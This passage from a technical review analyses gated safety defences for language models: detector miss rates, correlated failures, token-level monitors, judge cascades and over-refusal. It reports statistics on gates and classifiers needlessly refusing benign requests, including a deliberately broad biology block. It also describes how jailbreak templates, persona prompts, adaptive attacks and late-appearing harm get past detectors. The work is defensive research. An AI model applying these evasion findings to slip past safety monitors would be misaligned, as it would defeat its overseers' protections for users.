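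Mishra and colleagues also split a detector's advantage over the model's own refusals into two parts:

gain = −(share refused) × (share of those missed) + (share answered) × (share of those flagged)

At the medians, this is −0.32 × 0.06 + 0.68 × 0.18, or about −0.02 + 0.12. Mishra and colleagues' comparison treats the detector as a replacement for the model's refusals, so every refused prompt that the detector misses counts against it. A gate keeps those refusals, because a missed prompt goes to the base model, which refuses it. With a fixed refusal as the intervention, the first term drops out, and the gate stops the 12% of harmful prompts that the model would otherwise have "answered". The responses to most of those prompts may again have been harmless. The gate also adds false positives to the base model's needless refusals, whereas their comparison held the total number of false alarms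 fixed.

### When the estimate of s_B is wrong

A gate that uses the cost rule can also go wrong when the risk score is perfect, because the route depends on s_B too. Take a request with r = 0.3 and the costs used before: C_h = 20, C_o = 1, s_I = 0.98, o_I = 0.60 and o_B = 0.05. If the gate estimates s_B as 0.95, it expects the base model to cost about 0.34 and the intervention 0.54, so it chooses the base model. If s_B is really 0.50, the base model's expected cost is

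0.3 × 0.50 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 3.0

This is more than five times the cost of intervening. Other errors at the same r do much less damage.

| True s_B | Estimated s_B | Chosen path | Expected cost | Cost of the better path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | Base model | 3.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | Base model | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | Intervention | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | Intervention | 0.54 | 0.34 |

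At r = 0.3, the two paths have the same loss when s_B is about 0.916. An error in s_B has no effect if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of this threshold, so mistaking 0.50 for 0.80 adds no loss. An overestimate that crosses the threshold adds 0.06 to the loss for every 0.01 by which the true s_B is below 0.916.

The direction of an estimator's errors matters as well as their size. Estimating 0.95 when the true value is 0.50 carries a penalty of about 2.5, while the reverse error carries a penalty of about 0.2, a twelfth as much. In Gondil's experiment, nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes about its own refusals were of the kind with the larger penalty.

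A few large overestimates can change the right decision for a whole group of requests. Suppose most requests with an estimated s_B of 0.95 really have that value, but some have 0.50. Expected cost is linear in s_B, so if the gate can't tell these requests apart, only their average s_B matters. At r = 0.3, the gate should intervene on all of them once that average drops below 0.916, which happens when about 8% of the scores are overestimates.

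If the true s_B is 0.50 but the estimate is 0.95, the cutoff on r rises from 0.054 to 0.48. The error therefore changes the route only for requests with r between those two cutoffs.

An operator can check for this problem by judging the base model's answers to the harmful requests that the gate left with it. A high estimate of s_B makes the gate more likely to leave a request with the base model, so this group will contain more than its share of overestimates. Even if the estimates are right on average over all harmful requests, they can be too high on average for this group.

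### The error identity for gated correction

Factual correction has the same structure. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a program that checks the chemical formulas and other values in a language model's answer against reference databases. If a value fails the check, the program gives the model the reference value and has it answer again. In words, their identity for the error rate after correction is

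e₁ = e₀ × (1 − detection × repair) + (1 − e₀) × false flag × break

Here e₀ is the error rate before correction. Detection is the chance that the program flags a wrong value, and repair is the chance that a flagged wrong value becomes right. False flag is the chance that the program flags a correct value, and break is the chance that answering again makes a flagged correct value wrong.

For molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, detection 82% and repair 97%. The first term gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, and the observed error rate was 4%. The identity has to hold if all the rates come from the same set of answers, so this agreement is not strong evidence, but the calculation shows which stage limits the system. Across the kinds of value that Polat and colleagues tested, repair ranged from 80% to 97% and detection from 19% to 94%, so most of the variation in benefit came from detection.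 With Qwen3-235B, 59% of the committed formation energies were wrong, but the program caught none of the 57 errors and the model didn't improve.

For harmful requests, the corresponding identity is

attack success rate = c(1 − d_a·q) + (1 − c)·d_r·b

As before, c is the base model's compliance rate, and d_a is the share flagged among requests that the model would answer. We write q for the chance that the intervention makes the response to a request that the model would answer safe, d_r for the share flagged among requests that the model would refuse, and b for the chance that the intervention turns a refusal into a harmful answer. The casino request, where steering undid a correct refusal, is an example of the error that b measures.

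This form shows that an s_I of 0.98 can overstate how often the intervention fixes an unsafe answer. In the 60% version of the traffic example, the base model would have refused 780 of the 950 flagged requests and answered 170. If the intervention never spoils a refusal, all 19 failures are among those 170 answers. The intervention then fixes 151 of the 170, so q is 0.89. The 780 refusals also count towards s_I, although the base model would have produced them without the intervention. If b is above zero, some of the 19 failures are spoiled refusals and q is higher.

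The finding that detection is the bottleneck depends on a repair that nearly always works, so it may not hold elsewhere. Polat and colleagues had no such repair for formation energies, where they added a second detector that flagged a value when the model's repeated answers disagreed. Detection rose from 19% to about 94% where the program could extract values, but the error rate didn't fall. The second detector had no reference value to supply, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after regeneration. It also flagged nearly all of the correct values from one model. Similarly, a gate with weak steering, such as the one in *REINS*, can flag nearly every harmful prompt and still let many harmful answers through.

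The chemistry identity also has only one kind of error, a wrong value. When a false flag causes an error, the result is another wrong value, so Polat and colleagues can add the two terms. When a safety gate flags a benign request, the usual result is a needless refusal, which belongs in a separate equation for benign requests. Adding the two equations then requires the costs C_h and C_o.

The warning about models that are already good does apply to safety gates. If e₀ is zero, correction can only do harm, and the same is true of a gate when c is zero.

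### Steering and a fixed refusal behind one detector

To choose between two interventions, it helps to use the same detector for both so that d and f can't change. Bosco and Srinivasan compared steering with a fixed refusal this way. The table gives the share of attacks that succeed and the share of benign prompts refused. XSTest's benign prompts sound harmful but are easy for this detector, and OR-Bench-hard is a harder set of the same kind.

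| | Attack success | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-hard refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Steering | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

The over-refusal formula accounts for the last column. The detector flags 21% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, and the fixed refusal applies to all of these. The remaining 26.5 points of its 47.5% over-refusal rate must be prompts that the detector passed and the base model refused. Steering refuses 94% of the flagged prompts, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 0.94 + 0.265, or 46.2%, close to the measured 46.3%. The 6% of flagged prompts that steering does not refuse make up only about one in 100 of the OR-Bench-hard prompts.

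In the same figures, the detector flags 21% of the prompts, but the fixed refusal raises over-refusal by only 15 points because the base model would have refused some of the flagged prompts anyway. Those make up 6% of all prompts, or about 29% of the flagged ones, which is close to the base model's refusal rate of about 34% on unflagged prompts. Using one average for o_B would therefore cause little error on this benign set, unlike using one average for compliance on the harmful prompts in Karne's study.

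Bosco and Srinivasan found only one steering strength that worked. Weaker steering didn't stop the attacks, and stronger steering produced repetitive nonsense. They scored these results by looking for refusal phrases, which would have counted nonsense as a successful attack or as an answer to a benign prompt. At the working strength, they regenerated 50 responses and also scored them with Llama Guard. Attack success was 0% by both methods.

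A tie at 0% requires steering that never fails, and whether steering fails depends on the attack. In another test on the Falcon-Mamba model, prompts that asked the model to play a persona still succeeded 30.0% of the time with the gate. Attack success was the same when the researchers removed the detector and steered every prompt, so the failures must have come from the steering, not from prompts the detector missed. A fixed refusal behind the same detector would probably have stopped nearly all of these attacks.

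A softer intervention is better than a fixed refusal when it lets enough falsely flagged users get an answer. In the traffic example, a fixed refusal would remove the intervention's 19 failures but add about 4,000 needless refusals, or 210 for each harmful answer prevented. If one harmful answer is as bad as 20 needless refusals, the softer intervention is clearly better. Bosco and Srinivasan's steering has much less advantage over a fixed refusal because it refuses nearly every benign prompt that reaches it.

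### Detectors that miss together

An operator might hope to reduce misses by adding detectors and intervening whenever any of them flags a request. A harmful request then gets through only if every detector misses it. If three detectors each miss 5% of harmful requests, multiplying the rates gives 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is 1 harmful request in 8,000.

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector doesn't change the probability that the others will miss too. Misses are unlikely to be independent when detectors share training data, a base model or a definition of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code that multiplies miss rates and labels the step as an assumption. It also gives a case where the assumption fails. If the classifier for prompts can't read Telugu written in Latin letters,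 the classifier for responses probably can't either.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a design for safety controls on high-impact AI systems and gives upper bounds on the joint miss rate under three assumptions. Here, εⱼ denotes the miss rate of detector j.

- If nothing is known about how the misses are related, the bound is the smallest εⱼ.
- If the misses are independent, the bound is the product of all the εⱼ.
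- If a common cause can disable all the detectors at once, with probability at most γ, and the misses are otherwise independent, the bound is γ + (1 − γ) × the product of the εⱼ.

In the third case, εⱼ is the miss rate when the common cause is absent. When the common cause is present, every detector misses in the worst case, which contributes γ. When it is absent, the product of the εⱼ applies.

With three detectors that each have a 5% miss rate and γ = 1%, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%. This is 81 times the 0.0125% obtained by multiplying the three miss rates. Among the 1,000 harmful requests in the traffic example, the bound allows about 10 joint misses instead of 0.125. A fourth detector with the same miss rate would lower the bound only to about 1.0006%. To certify a joint miss rate below 0.1% from these assumptions, an operator would have to get γ below 0.1%, for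 example by using detectors built from different data and models. Making the existing detectors more accurate wouldn't be enough. Eslamimehr leaves γ for the operator to estimate from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and from tests under changed conditions.

For two detectors, there is an exact formula. If κ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + κ√[ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)]

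With two detectors at 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is about 1.7%, compared with 0.25% under independence.

The base model's own refusals are another layer of defence, so the formula also applies to a single detector and the model behind it. In the traffic example, the detector misses 5% of harmful requests and the base model complies with 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, which corresponds to the 10 harmful answers in the first version. The 30 harmful answers in the second version correspond to a joint rate of 3%, which requires a correlation of only 0.23. If the model complied with every harmful request that the detector missed, there would be 50 harmful answers.

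Extra detectors also add false positives. Three detectors that each flag 1% of benign requests can together flag up to 3%, which would raise the needless refusals added in the traffic example from about 5,500 to as many as 16,500. A fair test of extra detectors therefore has to hold the combined false positive rate fixed.

Karne ran such a test on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Of the 21 pairs among the seven detectors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. The best single detector, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 of the 344 through. The best pair, with each detector set to flag 1% of benign prompts, let 108 through but together flagged 1.8% of benign prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone also flagged 1.8%, it let 116 through, so nearly all of the pair's improvement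 came from flagging more prompts. When the combined rate had to stay at 1%, no pair that intervened when either detector flagged a prompt beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven detectors together let 184 requests through.

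## Why harmful outputs get past the gate

Adding detectors helps little if they all miss the same requests for the same reason. Operators need to know what causes the misses because different causes need different fixes. A detector that fails on unfamiliar requests needs different tests and training data, while a gate that decides too early needs to check the answer as well as the prompt.

### Unfamiliar requests and silent gate inversion

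The clearest example of a gate failing on unfamiliar inputs comes from an experiment unrelated to refusal. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a 25.7-million-parameter model that answers questions about cause and effect. Each prompt gives observations from a small invented world, and the model has to predict what would happen to Y if someone set X to a given value. In confounded worlds, the observed correlation between X and Y is misleading and can have the opposite sign from the true effect. On new confounded worlds, the model followed the correlation, although a linear probe could read the causal structure from its hidden states. Xun therefore built a gated intervention in which a detector would pick out the worlds where the model needed correction, and steering would push it to use the causal information.

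In the validation results from calibration on 40 worlds, the detector never fired on a world where the model needed no help, and it fired on half of the worlds where the model needed it. This pattern reversed on new worlds. The calibration figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract describes the calibration differently.

| New worlds | Intervention needed? | Generations | Gate opened |
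|---|---|---|---|
| 50 confounded | Yes | 2,400 | 0 |
| 40 ordinary | No | 640 in each of three runs | 44, 44 and 47 (6.9% to 7.3%) |

Xun calls this silent gate inversion. The paper describes intervention on the ordinary worlds as harmful, but the measured damage was slight, about 0.004 against Xun's limit of 0.05. Nearly all the harm came from the confounded worlds, where the gate never opened.

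The clean calibration was weak evidence because the validation split contained only 8 worlds. A detector that wrongly fired on 25% of ordinary worlds would still have a 10% chance of firing on none of 8, so calibration could not have ruled out the later rate of 7%. According to Xun, the detector missed worlds because it had learned what the calibration examples looked like rather than when the model needed help.

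An earlier test had already pointed to this problem. A probe separated the kinds of world with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.962. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Xun left one kind of world out of training, the probe's AUROC on that kind fell to 0.366, which means it ranked those worlds backwards more often than not.

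The failure was easy to misread because a system whose gate never opens behaves exactly like its base model. Xun first recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it, but the logs of individual generations later showed that no intervention had occurred. The base model itself had got the direction of the effect wrong in 25 of 27 worlds with a negative effect.

The formula for attack success shows why outcomes alone can't separate a closed gate from a useless intervention. If s_B and s_I are the same for flagged and missed requests, the gate lowers attack success by

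d(s_I − s_B)

where d is the share of harmful requests that it flags. A reduction of zero could mean that d is 0 or that s_I equals s_B. An operator who doesn't log d might replace a good intervention and leave a broken detector in place.

Xun's system had both faults. Removing the gate and steering every prompt reduced the model's bias toward the misleading correlation from 0.382 to 0.264. The target was 0.08, so a better detector alone would not have been enough.

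Xun recommends reporting how often the gate opens on the inputs it is meant for. The overall trigger rate in ordinary traffic is a poor substitute because it barely changes when detection fails. In the earlier example of one million requests, the gate flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones, or 1.09% of traffic. If it stopped detecting harmful requests altogether, it would still flag 1.00%. The operator therefore has to send the gate known harmful requests and log the share it flags. Ten requests would be enough to expose a complete inversion, but distinguishing a 95% detection rate from an 85% one takes about a hundred. The test requests should include kinds of harm that were not in the calibration data.

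Xun's numbers come from one tiny model and an artificial task, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens to safety gates. Bosco and Srinivasan measured a milder version on harmful prompts. They fitted a detector for Falcon-Mamba on 64 labelled prompts, then tested it on a category of harm absent from those prompts. The detector caught 62.8% of the harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 5% of benign ones.

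To address this, they estimated a harm direction on Llama-3.1-8B, which had more labelled data. They then used the same 64 prompts to fit a linear map between the two models' hidden states, and used the map to transfer the direction. Detection in the unseen category rose to 74.2%, a useful gain when labels are scarce, but the detector still missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. Leaving out one category at a time is also an easy check to run before deployment, since it needs no new data.

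### Detectors that respond to the template

A jailbreak template is stock text that a user puts around a request to make the model comply. Researchers often test a detector on harmful prompts inside templates and benign prompts without them. A detector that responds only to the template gets a perfect score on this test.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested for this fault by putting benign prompts inside the same templates. They first trained each detector on plain harmful and benign prompts, so it had never had to learn to ignore a template. They then retrained it with wrapped prompts of both kinds. The table gives the share of wrapped benign prompts that each version flagged.

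| Model and location of the detector | Trained on plain prompts | Retrained with wrapped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

Before retraining, only RWKV-6's detector responded to harm. On the other models, the template alone was usually enough to trigger the detector. Retraining fixed this everywhere except at one of the two locations tested in Zamba2, a model that combines attention and Mamba layers. At that location, a linear detector could not tell a benign prompt wrapped in the template from a harmful one, and the researchers conclude that the location has no usable trigger.

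In these tests, the fault itself did not cause the detectors to miss any harmful prompts. Both versions of each transformer's detector flagged every wrapped harmful prompt, so retraining hardly changed attack success. However, a 100% detection rate on familiar templates could give false confidence about harmful requests with other wording.

A detector that recognizes harmful prompts in one template can also miss them in another. RWKV-6's detector flagged every plain harmful prompt but none of the same prompts when they were placed in a different, widely known wrapper. A detector carried over from Llama missed the same wrapped prompts, so the cause was probably a change in RWKV-6's hidden states rather than one badly fitted classifier. An operator should therefore train the detector on one set of wrappers and test it on another.

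Attackers can also alter prompts to lower a detector's score, and whether the detector still catches them can depend heavily on the threshold. In one test on Falcon-Mamba, the detector flagged none of the altered prompts at a threshold of 0.5, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. But the altered prompts still scored above benign ones, so the same detector caught all of them when the threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts. This fix depends on a wide gap between benign and harmful scores, which real traffic may not provide.

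On Mistral, an attack designed with the intervention in mind raised the success rate against the gated system from 3.7% to 15.3%. With steering applied to every prompt, the rate was only 2.3%. The attack had weakened the detector, not the steering, so strengthening the steering would have been the wrong response.

### Harm that appears after the decision

A gate that reads only the prompt can decide correctly and still let a harmful answer through, because the model samples its words. The cost rule correctly sends the request with r = 0.3 and s_B = 0.95 to the base model, which still gives a harmful answer 1.5% of the time. A better estimate of r or s_B wouldn't identify which attempts those will be, so identifying them requires a gate that reads the answer.

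Later turns cause a similar problem. A conversation can start with harmless chemistry and turn harmful several messages later, or someone can split a harmful request into messages that each look innocent. A gate that scores only the first message can't detect either, and one that scores each message separately may miss the connection. Scoring the whole conversation at every turn gives the detector that context, but also more chances to be wrong. With a 1% false positive rate per turn and independent errors, about 18% of benign conversations would trigger the gate within 20 turns.

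Harmful content can appear late in an answer even when the gate has opened. Bosco and Srinivasan measured most of their results on the first 64 tokens of each answer. When they let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens with the same steering, attack success rose from 5.0% to 17.5% for one type of jailbreak and from 30.0% to 55.0% for persona prompts. They attribute the rise to answers that start with a disclaimer and then comply. Some of it may come from the judge counting nonsense as harmful, since at most a quarter of the longer answers were coherent. No steering strength they tried was effective while keeping answers of this length coherent. Returning a fixed refusal when the same detector fires, instead of steering, avoids the problem.

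Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, put the gate inside the generation process. They work with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Before each new token, a small linear classifier reads the last hidden state and estimates p_t, the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If p_t exceeds a threshold τ, the system switches on a safety adapter for the next K tokens. A counter c keeps track:

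- if p_t > τ, then c_{t+1} = K;
- otherwise, c_{t+1} = max(c_t − 1, 0).

The adapter is on at step t + 1 whenever c_{t+1} is above zero. With K = 8, an alarm at token 20 switches it on for tokens 21 to 28, and another alarm during that window restarts the count. Once the count reaches zero, the base model generates without the adapter.

To train the system, the researchers cut each unsafe answer at the point where it turned unsafe, then added a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The classifier learned to recognise the state just before the cut, and the adapter learned to write the transition and continuation.

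The following results are for Qwen3.5-9B with τ = 0.8 and K = 8. HADES uses images to strengthen harmful requests, and in MSSBench the image determines whether a request is safe.

| | Base model | SafeRI | Adapter always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, SPA-VL | 4.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers, HADES | 5.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Correct behaviour, XSTest | 90.5% | 90.5% | 81.3% |
| Correct behaviour, MSSBench | 52.3% | 56.9% | 66.1% |
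| General ability, average of three benchmarks | 67.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 |

SafeRI prevents most of the remaining harmful answers on SPA-VL and HADES, with almost no loss of general ability. On MSSBench, the always-on adapter gains about three times as much as SafeRI, so the classifier probably leaves the adapter off in many cases where it would help. On the other three models, SafeRI improves the average safety score by only 0.7 to 1.2 points.

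The gain against a determined attacker was also very small. In a test with an automated jailbreak method, attack success was 19% to 20% after one attempt and 24% to 25% after ten, whether or not SafeRI was running. The benchmark results may also look slightly better than they should, because Ma and colleagues chose τ and K using scores on some of the same benchmarks.

A separate test, which paired safe and unsafe openings of answers to the same XSTest prompts, supports the claim that the classifier uses the answer as well as the request. The classifier flagged 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. But most of the adapter's activations on the safety benchmarks followed clearly harmful requests, so a prompt-only gate could have flagged many of them. The amount of harm that only a token-level gate can catch has not been measured.

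### The cost of a late alarm

By the time SafeRI's classifier has produced p_t, the model has already computed the probabilities for token t, so the adapter can change only the tokens after it. Training the classifier to activate the adapter earlier lets it change more of the output but also activates it on more harmless answers, while training for later activation can let harmful text appear before the adapter starts.

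If the application shows text as the model writes it, the user has already read whatever came before the alarm. The operator can hold back the most recent tokens until later ones have passed the check. In the paper's speed test, SafeRI generated 20.5 tokens per second, so a 20-token buffer would delay the text by about a second. The monitoring also took time. On 20 harmful examples, answers took an average of 8.9 seconds with SafeRI and 7.5 seconds without it, even though SafeRI's answers were shorter.

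An operator can use conformal risk control to limit how often the alarm comes too late. The simplest version ends the answer at the first alarm:

1. Collect n harmful answers from the base model and mark where the harmful content begins in each.
2. Record the highest score that the monitor gave before that point.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers whose highest score was too low to trigger an alarm in time. Call this number k.
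4. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calibration set has 199 harmful answers and the limit is 5%. At a threshold of 0.8, the alarm is late or absent for 13 of them. Adding one to both counts gives 14/200, or 7%. At 0.7, the alarm is late or absent for 8, which gives 9/200, or 4.5%, so the operator would choose 0.7. On average, at most 5% of new harmful answers would then get past the monitor, provided they resemble those in the calibration set. The limit doesn't cover false alarms on benign answers.

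Counting every late alarm as a complete failure is strict, since an alarm that comes one word late may let little harm through. The loss could instead be the share of the harmful passage that the user sees, so an alarm 30 tokens into a 120-token passage would count as 0.25. However, an average loss of 5% could mean that every answer leaks 5% of its harmful passage or that 5% of answers leak all of it. A small share can also contain most of the harm if the most dangerous detail comes first.

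This procedure works for a system that stops the answer, because lowering the threshold never delays the first alarm. SafeRI keeps writing after an alarm, and more intervention doesn't always make its answers safer. When Ma and colleagues kept the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of 8, the average safety score fell from 88.9 to 86.5, about the same as with no intervention. An operator who wants a guarantee for this kind of system would need Learn-then-Test, which remains valid even when more intervention makes answers less safe.

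### When the detector gives no score

A detector may abstain when a request is unfamiliar. If the system then leaves the base model's answer in place, as RISA does, it fails open, and the gate offers no protection on the kinds of requests its designers know least about.

A system that fails closed applies the intervention whenever the detector gives no score. If the intervention is a fixed refusal, the system never answers an unscored harmful request, but it also refuses the unscored benign ones. RISA gave no score to 4% to 9% of the benign XSTest prompts, so failing closed could raise its over-refusal rate there by up to 4 to 9 percentage points.

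The model wrongly refuses many more requests if the detector fails completely and every request goes to the intervention. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered every prompt, the refusal rate on benign prompts that sound harmful rose from 10% to 87% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 11% to 69% on Mistral-7B.

An operator can use the cost rule to choose between the two defaults if they can estimate how many unfamiliar requests are harmful. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful requests are ten times as likely as benign ones to be unfamiliar. About 1% of unfamiliar requests are then harmful. If the base model answers half of the harmful ones and needlessly refuses 5% of the benign ones, a fixed refusal is worthwhile only when a harmful answer is more than about 190 times as bad as a needless refusal. An operator might reasonably fail open for ordinary misuse, but failing closed is easier to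 justify for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The default can therefore differ by subject if the system can still identify an unfamiliar request's subject.

### Passing doubtful requests to a stronger judge

An operator can send some doubtful requests to a slower, more accurate judge instead of applying one default to all of them. This arrangement, called a cascade, usually sends the judge the requests on which the faster detector is least certain. But the judge may also be wrong about those requests, and the detector may be confidently wrong about others.

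Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, send a request to the judge when they expect the judge to improve the result. They define the value of a call as

v = P_judge(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

where each P is the probability that the judge or the cheap probe assigns to the true label. Nobody knows the true label when a new request arrives, so a second probe learns to predict v from the same hidden states. The system calls the judge when the predicted value exceeds a threshold.

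Two of the paper's examples show how the uncertainty-based and value-based routers differ. In the first, the probe correctly scored a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes (0.051), but the judge wrongly scored it near 1. The uncertainty-based router would have sent the report to the judge and replaced a correct score with a wrong one, while the value-based router kept the probe's score. In the second, the probe confidently but wrongly scored a question about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. Because the probe was confident, the uncertainty-based router kept its score. The value-based router sent the question to the judge, which corrected the mistake.

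The researchers tested this on four datasets that label whether an interaction is high-stakes, which is not the same as harmful. The probes read the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was Gemma-3-27B. When the system could send at most 35% of inputs to the judge, choosing those inputs by value instead of uncertainty raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points.

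The gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points with a weak judge that did worse than the probe on average. The value-based system also stopped calling this judge once further calls no longer helped. It was allowed to call the judge on 80% of inputs but did so on only about 35%. An uncertainty-based system with a fixed quota would have called it on the full 80%.

The method can use Learn-then-Test to guarantee a minimum accuracy, but the guarantee isn't always available. Pona and colleagues asked for at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data.

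| | Statistical test | Observed accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that produced a usable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials that produced a threshold below 80% accuracy | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Inputs sent to the judge | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

Without the statistical test, the procedure broke the accuracy limit in more than 40% of trials. With the test, the system sent more than twice as many inputs to the judge, and a third of the trials produced no threshold. An operator would have to decide in advance what to do in that case, such as sending everything to the judge.

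Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a safety gate usually shouldn't do. The cost rule gives a different measure of what a call is worth. If the judge were always right about whether a request is harmful, consulting it would reduce the expected cost by the smaller of

r(s_I − s_B)C_h and (1 − r)(o_I − o_B)C_o

The first amount is what the judge saves when the gate would otherwise use the base model, and the second is what it saves when the gate would otherwise intervene. The two are equal at the cutoff r*, where the judge is most useful. With the costs used before and s_B = 0.50, the cutoff is 0.054, and a call there saves about 0.52. A call at r = 0.5, where the detector is least certain whether the request is harmful, saves only 0.275. A gate that sends the judge requests with scores near 0.5 would therefore save less per call than one that sends requests with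 scores near the cutoff.

A cascade can't correct an error on a request that never reaches the judge. The probe that predicts the value of calling the judge reads the same hidden states as the safety probe, so both can miss a new kind of harm. Sending the judge a random sample of unflagged traffic would often fail to reveal this. In the example of one million requests, the detector misses 50 harmful requests and leaves about 989,000 benign ones unflagged, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 40% chance of including a harmful request. Testing the cascade with known harmful requests of new kinds is a much more efficient way to check whether it sends them to the judge.

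## Why the gate refuses benign requests

A benign request can be refused for three reasons. The detector may misclassify it as harmful, the operator may have deliberately included it in the policy, or the base model may refuse it while the gate stays closed. The user sees much the same thing in each case, but retraining the detector fixes only the detector's errors.

The gate's log and the written policy are usually enough to tell the causes apart. Suppose a user asks "How can I kill a Python process?" and gets a refusal. If the log shows that the gate stayed closed, the base model refused on its own. If the gate opened, the detector was wrong, because no sensible policy forbids stopping a program. Suppose instead that a vaccine researcher asks how to grow a dangerous virus, and the gate opens. The researcher may be legitimate, but if the policy covers virology, the detector did what the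 operator trained it to do.

### Mistakes by the detector

RISA, the draft-checking method, raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on the benign half of XSTest from 4% to 14%. Chang and colleagues also ran its two scoring methods separately, and the hand-written patterns and the learned probe each gave a refusal rate of 9%. Each method added 5 percentage points by itself and the two together added 10, so they probably flagged mostly different questions.

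The share of benign prompts refused also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes at layers 14, 21 and 28 of the same model ranked harmful prompts above benign ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.991. But the whole system refused 9% of the benign prompts with layer 14 or 21, and 14% with layer 28, which RISA uses. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still make different mistakes near the threshold.

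RISA seldom refused questions that contained no alarming words. On 3,153 science and mathematics exam questions, it replaced 47 of Qwen2.5-3B's answers with refusals, 5 of Llama's and 2 of Qwen3-4B's. It changed none of the answers to 1,319 arithmetic word problems.

A detector built for a different task can do much worse. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on gated adapters, tested Meta's PromptGuard as a harm detector on XSTest. PromptGuard looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. It flagged nearly every prompt, including safe ones, because many safe prompts got high injection scores. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between the tasks, not to excessive caution in PromptGuard. Moving the threshold might have helped, but the experiment used PromptGuard's labels unchanged.

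### A deliberately broad policy: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains this as a deliberate choice. The model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic found in its assessments that it could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Legitimate and dangerous requests can also look alike. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

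Anthropic added a safety margin to the classifier. The classifier then blocked clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests that could serve harmful or benign purposes, and requests that were very likely benign but close to the boundary. The alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier, which would have kept the model from users in every other field.

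The classifiers cover more than biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, lists four areas:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware;
- a large fraction of dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design;
- distillation attacks, which try to extract what the model knows or its summarised reasoning;
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing machine-learning accelerators.

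When a classifier flags a request, the system usually runs it again on an Opus model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Opus 5 answers flagged biology and chemistry requests, and Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and support more clinical work. Requests about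 virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic says the change reached Claude, its apps and the Claude Platform for developers on 6 August, and that the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow.

The 85% figure counts fallbacks of every kind, so it doesn't measure the classifier's false positive rate. Anthropic changed the policy and retrained the classifier together, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research.

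Independent testers measured the launch version. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects their results:

| Tester | Requests tested | Share that fell back or got a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Its Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | About 8%, mostly science questions |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |

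These rates depend heavily on the subject, and benchmarks contain many specialist science questions that are rare in everyday conversation, so none of the rates is a good estimate for ordinary users. The near-100% rate is, however, consistent with Anthropic's account of the launch policy.

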